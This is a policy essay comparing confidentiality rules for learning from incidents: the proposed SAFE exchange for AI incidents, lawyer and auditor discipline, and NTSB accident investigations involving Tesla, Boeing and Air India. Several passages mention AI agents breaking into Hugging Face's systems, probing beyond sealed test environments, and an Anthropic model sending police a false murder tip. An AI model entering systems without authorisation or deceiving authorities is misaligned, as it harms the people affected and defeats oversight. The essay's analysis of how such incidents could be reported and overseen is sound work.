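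Denmark passed a patient safety law in 2004 that led to a national database of hospital incidents. Research among people who worked with the database found weak feedback to staff, shortcomings in how departments learned from reports, and signs that departments still focused on the individual who had made the mistake. The findings show that a hospital can collect reports and still do little with them, and that staff may go on feeling blamed after a reporting system is in place. They do not show that confidentiality fails to encourage candour.

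### SAFE, an exchange for AI incidents

The most developed attempt to bring this model to AI is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of it on 4 August 2026 through the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

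Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes terms under which members would report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. An operator would not be excused from reporting because the agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool use, and its credentials and permissions.

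Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible; Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour deadline for telling customers. Members would also send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary factual report would be made public within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on repairs would follow within 90.

The events of July 2026 show how short the confidential stage might be. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on Monday 20 July. If the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, its report to SAFE would have been due on 24 July, three days after OpenAI told the public. Anthropic had found its own three incidents by 24 July, so its report would have been due on 30 July, the day it published. In cases like these, SAFE could still keep details of the evidence confidential, but the incident itself would already be public.

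SAFE also covers a narrower range of behaviour than the year's incidents involved. For example, the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police involved no break-in and no confidential information, and seems to fit none of the main reporting categories.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's ASRS as its model but describes it as a system for analysing flight accidents, which ASRS refers elsewhere. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software surrounding an agent resembles a flight recorder. ASRS works mainly from what people write about their own mistakes, whereas a flight recorder is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. SAFE would collect both kinds of material, and confidentiality matters to them for different reasons. It may encourage people to report more frankly, but it doesn't change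 what a log records. Logs may still need protection because they can contain passwords, customer data or instructions for repeating an attack.

| | NASA's system | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | An individual | A member organisation |
| Who holds the reports | A public agency with no power to punish | The alliance, with governments as observers |
| Protection from penalties | Waiver of fines and suspensions, on conditions | No formal safe harbour |
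| Identity | NASA returns the strip and keeps no copy | Confidential report first; public factual report later, where appropriate |
| Serious cases | Crimes and accidents go to the authorities with names attached | Unauthorised access is a main reason to report |

Accascina objects most to the choice of custodian. NASA is a public agency with no commercial interest in aviation reports, whereas SAFE's participants include companies whose products might be at fault. The Linux Foundation says that governance would be neutral and that no single vendor would control the findings. Such governance would stop one company from burying a report, but might not stop several from agreeing that a finding was too awkward to publish. Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, reviewable and time-limited exceptions. The company concerned could correct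 errors and warn of dangers but would not have the final say on publication.

*Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, says the findings SAFE publishes would be de-identified. That could encourage members to report near misses frankly, but it would help much less with a serious incident, because the member's own factual report, if there is one, would presumably identify whose agent it was.

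The lack of immunity is harder to fix, since a private alliance can't waive a government's penalties or a victim's right to sue. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that the proposal had met very little resistance and that people wanted to share. Cybersecurity firms already exchange information about attackers, but it is easier to describe someone else's attack than to admit that your own agent carried one out.

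In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. SAFE was then a draft, with no record of reports to show whether companies would be frank.

### Keeping voluntary sharing apart from legal duties

The Frontier Model Forum runs an information exchange among six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting to governments. Voluntary sharing is ongoing, goes in several directions and depends on trust, while a compulsory report goes one way, to an authority, after a defined event. The Forum argues that companies would rationally tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so triggered a duty to tell a regulator. It also wants most near misses left to voluntary channels, because it thinks a very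 broad legal duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and discourage early warnings.

The argument suits the Forum's members, who would have to comply with any such duty, but Denmark's experience in 1997 supports part of it. People reported less when their information became available to outsiders. Denmark's 2001 law counts against the rest, because it combined compulsory reporting with strict confidentiality and reports increased. The rules on what a recipient may do with a report could matter more than whether the report is compulsory. The Forum could copy American aviation, which keeps its reporting channels separate, so filing with NASA does not excuse anyone from a report that another rule requires.

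The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at its member firms, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim. The agreement is also limited to vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A lesson about how on-call staff judge an alert, such as the one at OpenAI on 27 June, doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, though it may be what another developer most needs to hear.

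### Six developers and six thousand licence holders

Removing names from reports protects people better when the group is large. Denmark had more than 6,000 aviation licences when it reported its results, whereas the Forum's exchange has six members. If each detail in a report ruled out half of the remaining candidates, a reader would need about 13 details to identify one person among 6,000, but at most three to identify one company among six. Real details don't halve the candidates so neatly, but identifying one of six would still take far fewer of them.

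Reports on compromised AI agents need many details that would also identify the developer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* draws on 23 experts to list what such a report should cover, including the agent's memory, its level of autonomy, its tools and their versions, the systems connected to it, and the messages it exchanged. These details help another team reproduce the failure. The experts also warn that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself.

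A short warning can avoid much of this problem. A notice saying "check whether your sealed test environments are really sealed" would have told Anthropic what to look for in its test records without identifying anyone. But an unsigned notice might not have led Anthropic to search all of those records, because a named competitor's public embarrassment probably gets more attention.

De-identified warnings would be most useful for near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes anything when an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. People outside the developer are unlikely to know about such an event, so readers of a de-identified account would have no matching news story from which to identify the company.

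Confidentiality also has to overcome different fears when the reporter is a company. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear with a waiver. A company fears lawsuits, losing customers and helping its rivals, and its lawyers may shape the account before anyone outside reads it. NASA's conditions for protection would also fit a company badly. An agent's break-in might count as a crime or an accident, and either would end the protection. Requiring a clean record over five years is a very different test for a company running thousands of agents than for one pilot.

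Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot's report, but an AI oversight body that relies on volunteered evidence sees only what developers report. A pilot who may already have been seen on radar therefore gains a lot from immunity by reporting first, while a developer whose agent misbehaved entirely inside its own systems gains little, because it is unlikely to be caught. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after the disclosures of that summer. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none existed.

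Engineers at a developer are in a position much closer to the pilot's. The company can report frankly only if they speak frankly first, and SAFE's promise to the company doesn't protect them from the company itself. Removing an engineer's name may not help, because a manager will often know who worked on a given test.

European aviation law limits how employers may respond to reports. According to Traficom's *Just culture*, guidance from the Finnish transport authority, employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report they wrote or are mentioned in, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Such a rule could work in a company of any size, since it applies even when everyone knows who made the report, but it doesn't guarantee that people will report. Bjørn and Grønlykke interviewed 13 European airline captains for a student thesis in 2025 and found that they generally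 liked the just-culture principle, but that it had not yet improved reporting as much as it could. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they give some reason to doubt that written protection alone will change behaviour.

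## Confidential until charged: the model of professional discipline

Blame-free reporting systems make exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct, and somebody has to investigate those cases and decide whether to punish anyone. In the professions, disciplinary bodies do this work, and they also have to decide when to name the accused. In most American states, an accusation against a lawyer stays confidential until the disciplinary body has enough evidence to charge the lawyer publicly. A similar rule for AI might spare an innocent engineer a public accusation without letting a developer hide a serious one.

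### From complaint to formal charge

Anyone can complain about a lawyer. In *Civil Rights Corps v. LaSalle* (2026), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how complaints are handled in the part of New York State that includes Queens. Staff first check that they have authority over the lawyer and that the alleged conduct would break a professional rule. If so, the chief attorney can open an investigation and ask the lawyer to respond. Investigators can interview witnesses, issue subpoenas and question the lawyer under oath. A lawyer who refuses to cooperate risks suspension during the investigation.

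The staff then report to a committee of at least 21 volunteers. The committee can dismiss the complaint, send a letter of advice, issue a private admonition or authorise formal charges. To authorise charges, it must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds (well short of proof) to believe that the lawyer committed misconduct serious enough for public discipline. The committee files the charges with a state court and serves them on the lawyer. If the facts are disputed, a referee may hear the evidence. The court then dismisses the case, sends it back for private discipline, or censures, suspends or disbars the lawyer.

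The American Bar Association's *Rule 16* (2020), a model for state courts to adopt, ends confidentiality once the disciplinary body has found probable cause and has filed and served formal charges. The hearing and the agency's records, including those from the investigation, are then public. The prosecuting lawyers' working papers and the panel's deliberations stay confidential. Anyone can ask for a protective order to keep particular evidence, such as a client's medical records, private.

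Before charges, the agency may disclose only that an investigation exists, what it is about and what stage it has reached, and only in four situations:

- the lawyer has waived confidentiality;
- the case rests on a criminal conviction or on discipline in another jurisdiction;
- the public already knows about the allegations;
- someone needs to be told in order to protect the public, the courts or the profession.

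Few complaints reach a formal charge. In 2022 the New York committee issued over two hundred letters of advice or admonitions, dismissed nearly a thousand complaints for failing to state a violation, and sent 15 cases to the court. Under the Bar Association's rule, only about one in eighty of these outcomes would have become public. New York's rule, a 1945 statute, was stricter and kept everything sealed unless the court imposed public discipline.

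### Reputation, witnesses and private repair

Acosta, Apuzzo and Perez (2025), in *Attorney Grievances*, defend the New York system on behalf of the state's bar association. They say more than 90% of grievances lead to no discipline and investigations routinely last 18 to 24 months, long enough for an unproven allegation to ruin a lawyer who practises alone. Clients often attach financial or health records to a complaint, trusting these will stay private, and witnesses speak more freely when they don't expect their words to appear online.

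They also argue that confidentiality makes it easier to correct problems. A lawyer who has missed deadlines under stress can accept counselling, training or an audit of client accounts without a public dispute. If every such arrangement were publicized, lawyers would contest even minor charges. The argument applies fairly well to AI, since a developer that can repair a faulty safeguard in private has less reason to deny that it was faulty.

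The dismissal rate overstates how many complaints are baseless. *Lawyer Regulation for A New Century* (1992), the report of the American Bar Association's McKay Commission, found that some jurisdictions dismissed up to 90% of complaints, mostly because the alleged conduct broke no ethics rule. Many of the clients whose complaints were dismissed still had good reason to be unhappy, for instance because their lawyer had overcharged them or worked too slowly. Similarly, the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but nobody disputes that it happened.

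### The case for openness

The McKay Commission originally proposed that records be public from a complainant's first contact with the agency. The ABA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, amended this so that records would become public only on a finding of probable cause. Florida's version of the amendment would also have opened the files on dismissed complaints, but a New York delegate got that part removed.

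The Commission argued that secrecy rules protect nobody when a case attracts public attention, because the public learns the main allegations elsewhere. The agency then has to refuse to confirm or deny its own investigation, so it appears to be hiding something or doing nothing. If a case attracts no attention, a public file does little damage. Openness also makes it harder for officials to destroy evidence or cover up complaints against influential lawyers.

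Leslie Levin, a law professor, argued in *The Case for Less Secrecy in Lawyer Discipline* (2007) that the public should be able to learn more about lawyers' disciplinary records. The Second Circuit relied on her history of the subject. Before the twentieth century, courts in England and the United States disciplined lawyers in public, and newspapers gave colourful accounts of the proceedings. Secrecy developed later, as bar associations took over much of the disciplinary work.

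Closed files also make it hard to judge the disciplinary body. The American Journalism Review describes a Pennsylvania system that kept files closed until the state's supreme court was ready to impose discipline, sometimes years after the complaint. Until then, outsiders could not tell how long a case was taking. A post on the Marquette University Law School website says that Wisconsin's regulator saw nothing unethical in a district attorney's sexual text messages, then reversed itself after a public outcry. Supporters of openness can say that publicity corrected a bad decision, but defenders of secrecy worry about regulators changing their minds because of an outcry.

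The strongest argument for openness is that some people have to make a decision before the investigation ends. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, recounts an Oregon legislator's story about a woman who asked a state health board whether anyone had complained about her surgeon. The board said nobody had, although there were so many complaints that an investigation was under way. She had the operation, and it left her blind. The story is second-hand. A company deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its servers could be in much the same position. An agency that must keep an investigation confidential can at least decline to answer rather than give false reassurance.

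### Did openness harm lawyers in Oregon?

Oregon has the longest experience with open complaint files. An old court rule, quoted in *Sadler v. Oregon State Bar*, kept disciplinary investigations and hearings closed unless the bar's board decided otherwise. In its 1976 decision in that case, the state's supreme court treated the bar's complaint files as public records. Since then, the files have been open from the day a complaint arrives.

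The McKay Commission looked at Oregon, which had fifteen years of experience with openness, and at Florida and West Virginia, which had opened the files on dismissed complaints. It found no evidence that openness had harmed innocent lawyers in any of the three states. In West Virginia, reporters examined the files for a while and then lost interest. Officials in all three states told the Commission that public scrutiny motivated their staff to do better work.

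The Oregon Sunshine Committee's *Summarized Testimony of Nik Chourey, Oregon State Bar Deputy General Counsel* (2023) likewise records that open files had not impaired the bar's ability to discipline lawyers, and that the bar had not seen the feared drop in witness cooperation. Oregon still withholds some information, including legal advice, clients' confidences, home addresses and health details.

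This evidence comes largely from people who ran the open systems and were proud of them. A bar can count the witnesses who refuse to talk to it, but it never hears from clients who decided not to complain because the file would be public. The evidence also lacks a before-and-after count like the one from Danish aviation, so the effect of openness on the number of complaints is unknown. The Commission's findings predate search engines, and Acosta and colleagues reasonably point out that an allegation can now circulate online indefinitely.

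Openness had critics in Oregon too. After a 2014 review, a state bar committee proposed sealing complaints until the bar filed a formal charge or resolved the case, and expunging them after three years. The committee feared that people could smear a lawyer simply by filing a complaint. One member dissented, claiming that a colleague then facing discipline had influenced the committee too much. That colleague was later exonerated. The 2023 testimony shows that the files stayed open.

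Elsewhere, the ABA's compromise has largely prevailed. About 25 years after the McKay report, the American Inns of Court's *Back to the Beginning of the Ethics Column* found that a large majority of American jurisdictions had opened disciplinary records and proceedings at least in part. New York conceded in the LaSalle case that it was one of only four states that still kept proceedings closed until a court upheld the charges.

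### Who may talk while the file is closed

A confidentiality rule can bind the agency's own staff with little legal difficulty, but binding anyone else is harder in the United States because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press.

In *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish an outsider for publishing truthful information about a confidential inquiry into a judge's conduct. In October 1975 the *Virginian-Pilot* had accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a judge, and it named him. Virginia made it a crime to disclose such an inquiry, and its courts convicted the newspaper's publisher. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction but left open whether a state could punish participants in the inquiry for disclosing it.

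The Second Circuit's *Kamasinski v. Judicial Review Council* (1994) took up that question. Theodore Kamasinski had complained about a judge to Connecticut's Judicial Review Council, and he challenged a law that restricted what complainants and witnesses could say until the Council had decided whether there was probable cause. The court distinguished three kinds of information:

| What a participant wants to disclose | May the state forbid it during the investigation? |
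|---|---|
| What they saw or believe about the judge's conduct | No |
| The fact that they complained or testified | Yes |
| What they learned from the Council, such as other witnesses' testimony | Yes |

The court accepted that witnesses may be less candid if they expect reporters to ask whether they testified. It also worried that complainants could use publicity to harass judges. But it allowed the ban only until the Council decided whether there was probable cause. After that, the state could no longer justify the ban, whatever the Council had decided.

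In *R.M. v. Supreme Court of New Jersey* (2005), a person who had filed a grievance against a lawyer challenged a court rule requiring complainants to keep the matter confidential. New Jersey's highest court held that the rule violated the First Amendment and that complainants could speak publicly about the grievance, including the fact that they had filed it. New Jersey's current rule, reproduced in *Discipline of Members of the Bar*, places the duty of confidentiality on the director of the disciplinary office. If the lawyer breaches confidentiality, the director may disclose that a grievance is pending, its subject and its stage.

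The LaSalle decision of July 2026 goes further because it concerns what the public may see as well as what participants may say. In 2021 six law professors filed 21 complaints against current and former Queens prosecutors and posted them online. A state court had found that one of these prosecutors told falsehoods that helped send three men to prison for more than twenty years. The disciplinary committee refused to tell the professors whether it would investigate, and none of the complaints had led to public discipline by the time of the decision.

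The Second Circuit held that the public has a presumptive right to attend any formal hearings on these complaints and to see the related records and the committee's decisions. New York can keep them secret only if it makes specific findings on the record that secrecy is essential to protect a higher interest and is no broader than necessary. The chief attorney's screening decisions stay confidential because nobody appealed the lower court's ruling that this work is purely investigative. The committee's internal reports also stay confidential because the professors hadn't asked for them.

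The ruling applies only to these 21 complaints, but its reasoning could extend to many more. According to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Federal court upholds ruling opening prosecutor discipline records to the public*, the state bar association warned of practical difficulties for the committees. News organisations are pressing for more disclosure in a separate case about unsealing a lawyer's disciplinary proceeding. Campaign for Accountability's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), dated 25 August, lists USA Today, Hearst, The New York Times and ProPublica among the publishers seeking to take part.

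The bar association's position had been weakening even before the ruling. Simon (2006) wrote in *Confidential Disciplinary Proceedings & First Amendment* that the association had so far opposed every effort to open proceedings at an earlier stage. By 2025 its lawyers accepted that the legislature could choose to open them once the committee filed formal charges, though they objected to a court making that choice.

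### Auditors: closed hearings and a year to make repairs

Two rules for American auditors keep more information confidential than the ABA's model does. Both come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets.

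The Act closes the Board's disciplinary hearings unless the Board finds good cause to open them and the parties consent, so an accused firm can keep its own hearing private. If the Board imposes a penalty and the firm appeals to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the appeal usually delays both the penalty and its publication. Companies may therefore keep hiring an auditor without knowing that the Board has charged it, and the auditor gains time by contesting every step.

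In 2011, Senators Jack Reed and Chuck Grassley first introduced a bill to open these hearings to the public. Supporters cited a firm that had issued 29 more audit reports on public companies while its case was pending. The SEC generally brings its own cases against auditors in public, so the same misconduct can lead to a public or a secret case depending on which body brings the charge.

The Act's other confidentiality rule covers the Board's inspections of firms. The Board publishes the faults it found in particular audits but initially withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality-control system, meaning the training, supervision and checks that should prevent such faults. If the firm fixes the quality-control problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the criticisms stay private permanently. Otherwise, the Board can publish them.

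Publication can take much longer than 12 months. In October 2011 the Board released its criticisms of Deloitte from a May 2008 report, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest firms. For almost three and a half years, investors who relied on Deloitte's audits did not know what the Board had found.

Some evidence suggests that firms have reason to fear publication. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that smaller audit firms lost market share after the Board published its criticisms of their quality control. This doesn't prove that the threat of publication makes firms improve. These firms had failed to satisfy the Board for a year, and clients might have left because they had noticed poor work themselves. Measuring the deterrent effect would require comparing similar firms with and without the threat, which is difficult when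 the same law covers all of them.

Both rules are written into the Act, so the Board can't abandon them by itself. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill.

The systems differ most in what brings confidentiality to an end:

| System | What ends confidentiality |
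|---|---|
| Oregon lawyers | Most records are open from the start |
| ABA model for lawyers | Probable cause and a formal charge |
| New York lawyers, under the 1945 statute | Public discipline by the court |
| Audit firms: disciplinary hearings | A final penalty, usually after any appeal |
| Audit firms: quality-control criticisms | Failure to repair within 12 months |

### No licence to lose

Lawyers cooperate with a confidential investigation largely because they need a licence to work, whereas AI engineers can work without one. A professional society such as the Association for Computing Machinery can expel a member for breaking its code of ethics, but nobody has to join it to build an AI model. Licensing has also attracted few software engineers. The council that runs American engineering exams announced in 2018 that it would drop its software exam, after only 81 people had taken it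 in five sittings.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the profession should set its own standards and discipline its members. A disciplinary body could then take away an engineer's licence. But this might also blame the wrong people. OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May describes messages that several leaders failed to understand, and disciplining one engineer would do little about that.

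The model fits the people who check AI systems better than those who build them. An auditor or verifier whose work depends on official recognition can lose that recognition, and its clients need to know whether they can trust it. In California, an early 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and revoke the designation if an organisation lost its independence from the industry, failed to follow its own plan, or certified a model that then caused significant harm. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would have required a state agency to enrol AI auditors and set up a way for people to report misconduct by them. The agency would have kept each report while the auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterwards, and could have shared it with other agencies for enforcement.

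A reporting channel like this covers only the first stage of the disciplinary process for lawyers. To decide what the public should see, and when, a state would also need someone to screen the reports, a standard such as probable cause, and a public charge when that standard is met. Without these, an agency that kept the reports confidential could leave an auditor's clients unaware of ten years of serious complaints, while one that released them could let a malicious competitor damage the auditor with a single false report.

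### When the accused is a company

The argument from reputation is weaker for a frontier developer than for a lawyer who works alone. The lawyer can lose every client over an unproven allegation, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can survive one and pay people to answer it. Its engineers are more vulnerable than the company is. A disciplinary rule for AI could therefore make the company's name public early, perhaps as soon as an investigation opens, and keep the names of individual staff confidential until they are charged.

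The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, posts final orders on complaints against judges online but generally omits the judge's name if the complaint is dismissed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Attorney and judicial discipline*. Publishing a decision without the company's name would rarely work for frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them that readers could usually tell which one was involved.

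The public knew about many of the 2026 incidents before any disciplinary body could have acted. Rule 16 deals with such cases sensibly. After OpenAI's post of 21 July, a body with a similar rule could have confirmed that it was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, and later said what stage the investigation had reached, while keeping the interviews closed. That would avoid the silence that the McKay Commission criticised.

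The Kamasinski distinctions also suggest that a state could not forbid a victim such as Hugging Face to publish what it had found in its own logs. The state might be able to stop the company, at least for a while, from repeating what investigators had told it about OpenAI's staff. These cases limit only what governments can forbid. If a developer asks a victim to sign a confidentiality agreement in return for a fuller explanation, contract law mostly governs what the victim may then disclose.

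The auditors' rule on repairs may be the most useful for AI, particularly for near misses and weak safeguards that outsiders haven't noticed. An outside body would publish a problem if the developer didn't fix it within a set time. Twelve months would be far too long, since only about six weeks passed at OpenAI between the warning signs in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face. The deadline would also need to apply to the safeguard rather than the model. Otherwise, a developer could meet it by retiring the model and carrying the same fault over to the next one.

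Someone independent would also have to check the repair. PCAOB inspectors can return to an audit firm, which must stay registered with the Board to audit listed companies. An AI developer has no comparable reason to let an inspector in unless a law or contract requires it.

Discipline and learning conflict sharply under Rule 16 because once the agency files a formal charge, a witness's statement can become public unless a protective order covers it. In the invented case, the engineer who set up the faulty filter would be unwise to speak freely to investigators who might later charge her and publish what she said. The developer could run a separate disciplinary inquiry that used the system's logs but had no access to her learning interview. It would have to keep the two inquiries separate from the day the incident came to light, because an investigator can't unlearn what she has already told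 him.

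## Letting only the investigator speak: accident boards and outside evaluators

Accident investigators avoid part of the conflict between learning and discipline by leaving discipline to someone else. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tries to establish why an accident happened and how to prevent the next one, and doesn't decide who is to blame or who must pay. But it relies on the companies whose products may have failed, and they have strong reasons to publish their own explanation first. The Board's party system therefore lets them take part in the investigation on the condition that they leave public statements about it to the Board.

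Outside evaluators of AI systems depend on developers in much the same way but have no comparable authority over them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could remove information from their report.

### What companies sign

The Board has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, most of them in aviation, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. It can't employ experts on every type of aircraft, locomotive and pipeline, so it borrows them from manufacturers, airlines and other organisations. In aviation only the FAA has an automatic right to take part. The Board chooses the other parties and admits only people whose technical knowledge it needs. It excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants.

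Each company's representative signs NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* and agrees to follow the guidance attached to it. The main commitments are:

- to withhold nothing relevant from the Board;
- to pass nothing to colleagues outside the investigation without the permission of the investigator in charge;
- to give the public no findings, opinions or analysis;
- not to use the investigation to prepare for a lawsuit, or later claim privilege in one over material received through it.

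These restrictions end in two steps. A company can normally share the facts internally once the Board has finished collecting them, but it can't comment publicly on possible findings, including the cause, until the Board adopts its final report. As an exception, a manufacturer that needs to warn its customers about a hazard can send a draft warning to the investigator in charge and release it once the investigator approves.

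The Board publishes facts well before it decides on a cause. Company specialists and Board investigators work in groups and write up what they find. A specialist who disagrees signs the notes and records the objection. The Board's group leader turns the notes into a factual report, which the companies check for accuracy before the Board puts it in a public file. Companies take no part in the analysis, but they can submit their own proposed findings, which the Board also publishes. Board members then settle the cause at a public meeting. A manufacturer can therefore argue its case in public, where readers can compare its argument with the evidence.

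Until then, the Board wants "one official voice" (NTSB, *Media Resources*). Its guidance for companies (NTSB, 2024) bars their lawyers and press officers from the nightly progress meetings at an accident site. But it lets a company's coordinator brief the press officers afterwards, so they may still know a good deal that they can't make public.

Critics object that the system admits the manufacturer but not the victims. Lawline's *Who Gets to Talk*, a course for lawyers, points out that victims and their families can't become parties, though they may have the greatest interest in what went wrong. The Board can reply that it also excludes the manufacturer's lawyers, and that the manufacturer's engineers have no say in the analysis. This only partly answers the objection, because engineers who help collect the facts can influence which facts the Board has to analyse.

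### Tesla is removed and keeps talking

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, a 38-year-old engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla joined the investigation as a party. *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), a Bloomberg timeline in Fortune, shows how quickly the arrangement broke down. On 27 March Tesla blamed the damaged barrier for the crash's severity and said it would share nothing more until the investigation ended. Three days later it announced that Huang had been using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash.

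The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Elon Musk on 6 April to explain the rules and warn that the Board typically removes companies that break them. Musk said Tesla wanted to stay in the investigation. Within days Tesla issued another statement, claiming that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. On 11 April Sumwalt told Musk that the Board was removing Tesla. In the letter confirming this, the Board described the statement as incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause (NTSB, 2018). Tesla insisted that it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that it had done so to pre-empt its removal.

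Tesla said in its defense that it could not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for more than a year, and Musk wrote that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately. *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018) reports Sumwalt's reply that nothing in the agreement stops a company from acting swiftly against a threat to public safety. Sumwalt's argument was stronger, since most of what Tesla published concerned Huang's conduct and was of little use to drivers of other Teslas. But Tesla's complaint about delay was reasonable, since the Board adopted its final report in February 2020, almost two years after the crash. The report found that the driver was distracted, as Tesla had implied, but also that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations.

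Tesla's penalty was mild. It lost its place in one investigation and the inside information that came with it, but it remained a party to two other investigations of its cars, and the Board still expected it to answer requests for data. Korosec observed that leaving also freed Tesla to share information that could influence public opinion. Expulsion therefore does little to deter a company that mainly wants to speak publicly.

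### Boeing stays in and loses access

The Board handled Boeing differently. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later, but in March the Board had to remind the company to protect investigative information.

On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, held a press briefing about improvements at the company. According to the Board's letter to Boeing's chief executive, NTSB (2024), she released non-public information and speculated about possible causes of the blowout. Boeing also portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the work on the door plug. The Board denied this, saying it was looking for the probable cause and not blaming any individual. It found that some of what Boeing had told reporters was either inaccurate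 or new to the Board, and if the new information was true, reporters had received evidence before the investigators did.

A week earlier, Boeing's chief engineer, Howard McKenzie, had commented on a separate investigation, into a Southwest Airlines 737 Max that had rolled and yawed in flight. He said the event had nothing to do with design or manufacturing, though the Board had not ruled out either.

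NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) sets out the penalties. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information the Board was producing. The Board said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. It also said it would give details of the disclosures to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over an earlier deferred prosecution agreement. Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* reports that Boeing deeply regretted some of its comments and said it had meant them to make clear its responsibility for the accident.

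This penalty was better designed than Tesla's. Boeing lost much of the benefit of being a party but still had to keep quiet, and the Board could expel it if it spoke again.

Neither case suggests that the threat of sanctions reliably deters companies. A direct warning to Musk kept Tesla quiet for about four days. Boeing knew the rules as well as almost any company, but neither Tesla's removal six years earlier nor the Board's reminder in March stopped it. But companies that wanted to speak and decided against it leave no record, and with about 2,500 investigations a year, there may be many of them.

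### Air India: eighteen months without a cause

Even if every party obeys the rules and stays silent, other people can offer their own explanations. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. It found that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved to "cutoff" seconds after take-off. One pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other had denied doing so. The report did not identify which pilot said what or explain why the switches had moved.

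The Bureau had released facts before findings, as staged release requires. But the facts seemed to implicate one of the two dead pilots, and the Bureau gave no explanation with them. The captain's father accused Bureau officials of implying, on a visit to his home, that his son had cut off the fuel. He asked the Supreme Court to order an independent investigation, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). Others suspected the aircraft. The Week's *Die another day* (2026) described persistent conspiracy theories, including allegations that outsiders had influenced the preliminary report to shift blame onto the pilots. The government still had no conclusion to offer on the first anniversary, when, as IANS's *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026) reported, it asked the media and the public not to speculate.

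The government then told the court to expect a draft final report in a sealed cover in early October 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). On 18 November the government's lawyer said the investigation was nearly finished and asked for another two to three weeks. Other countries involved in the investigation were also due to comment on the draft before publication.

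In late November the Federation of Indian Pilots urged the Bureau to examine an electrical fire on the same aircraft in January 2022. It wanted the Bureau to review the aircraft's full technical history before drawing conclusions. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* shows that the federation was careful not to claim that the fire had caused the crash. NDTV's *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था* published photographs of the burnt power panel and details from maintenance logs, and said the airline had reportedly replaced the panel in 2022. At the start of December the final report still had no publication date, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

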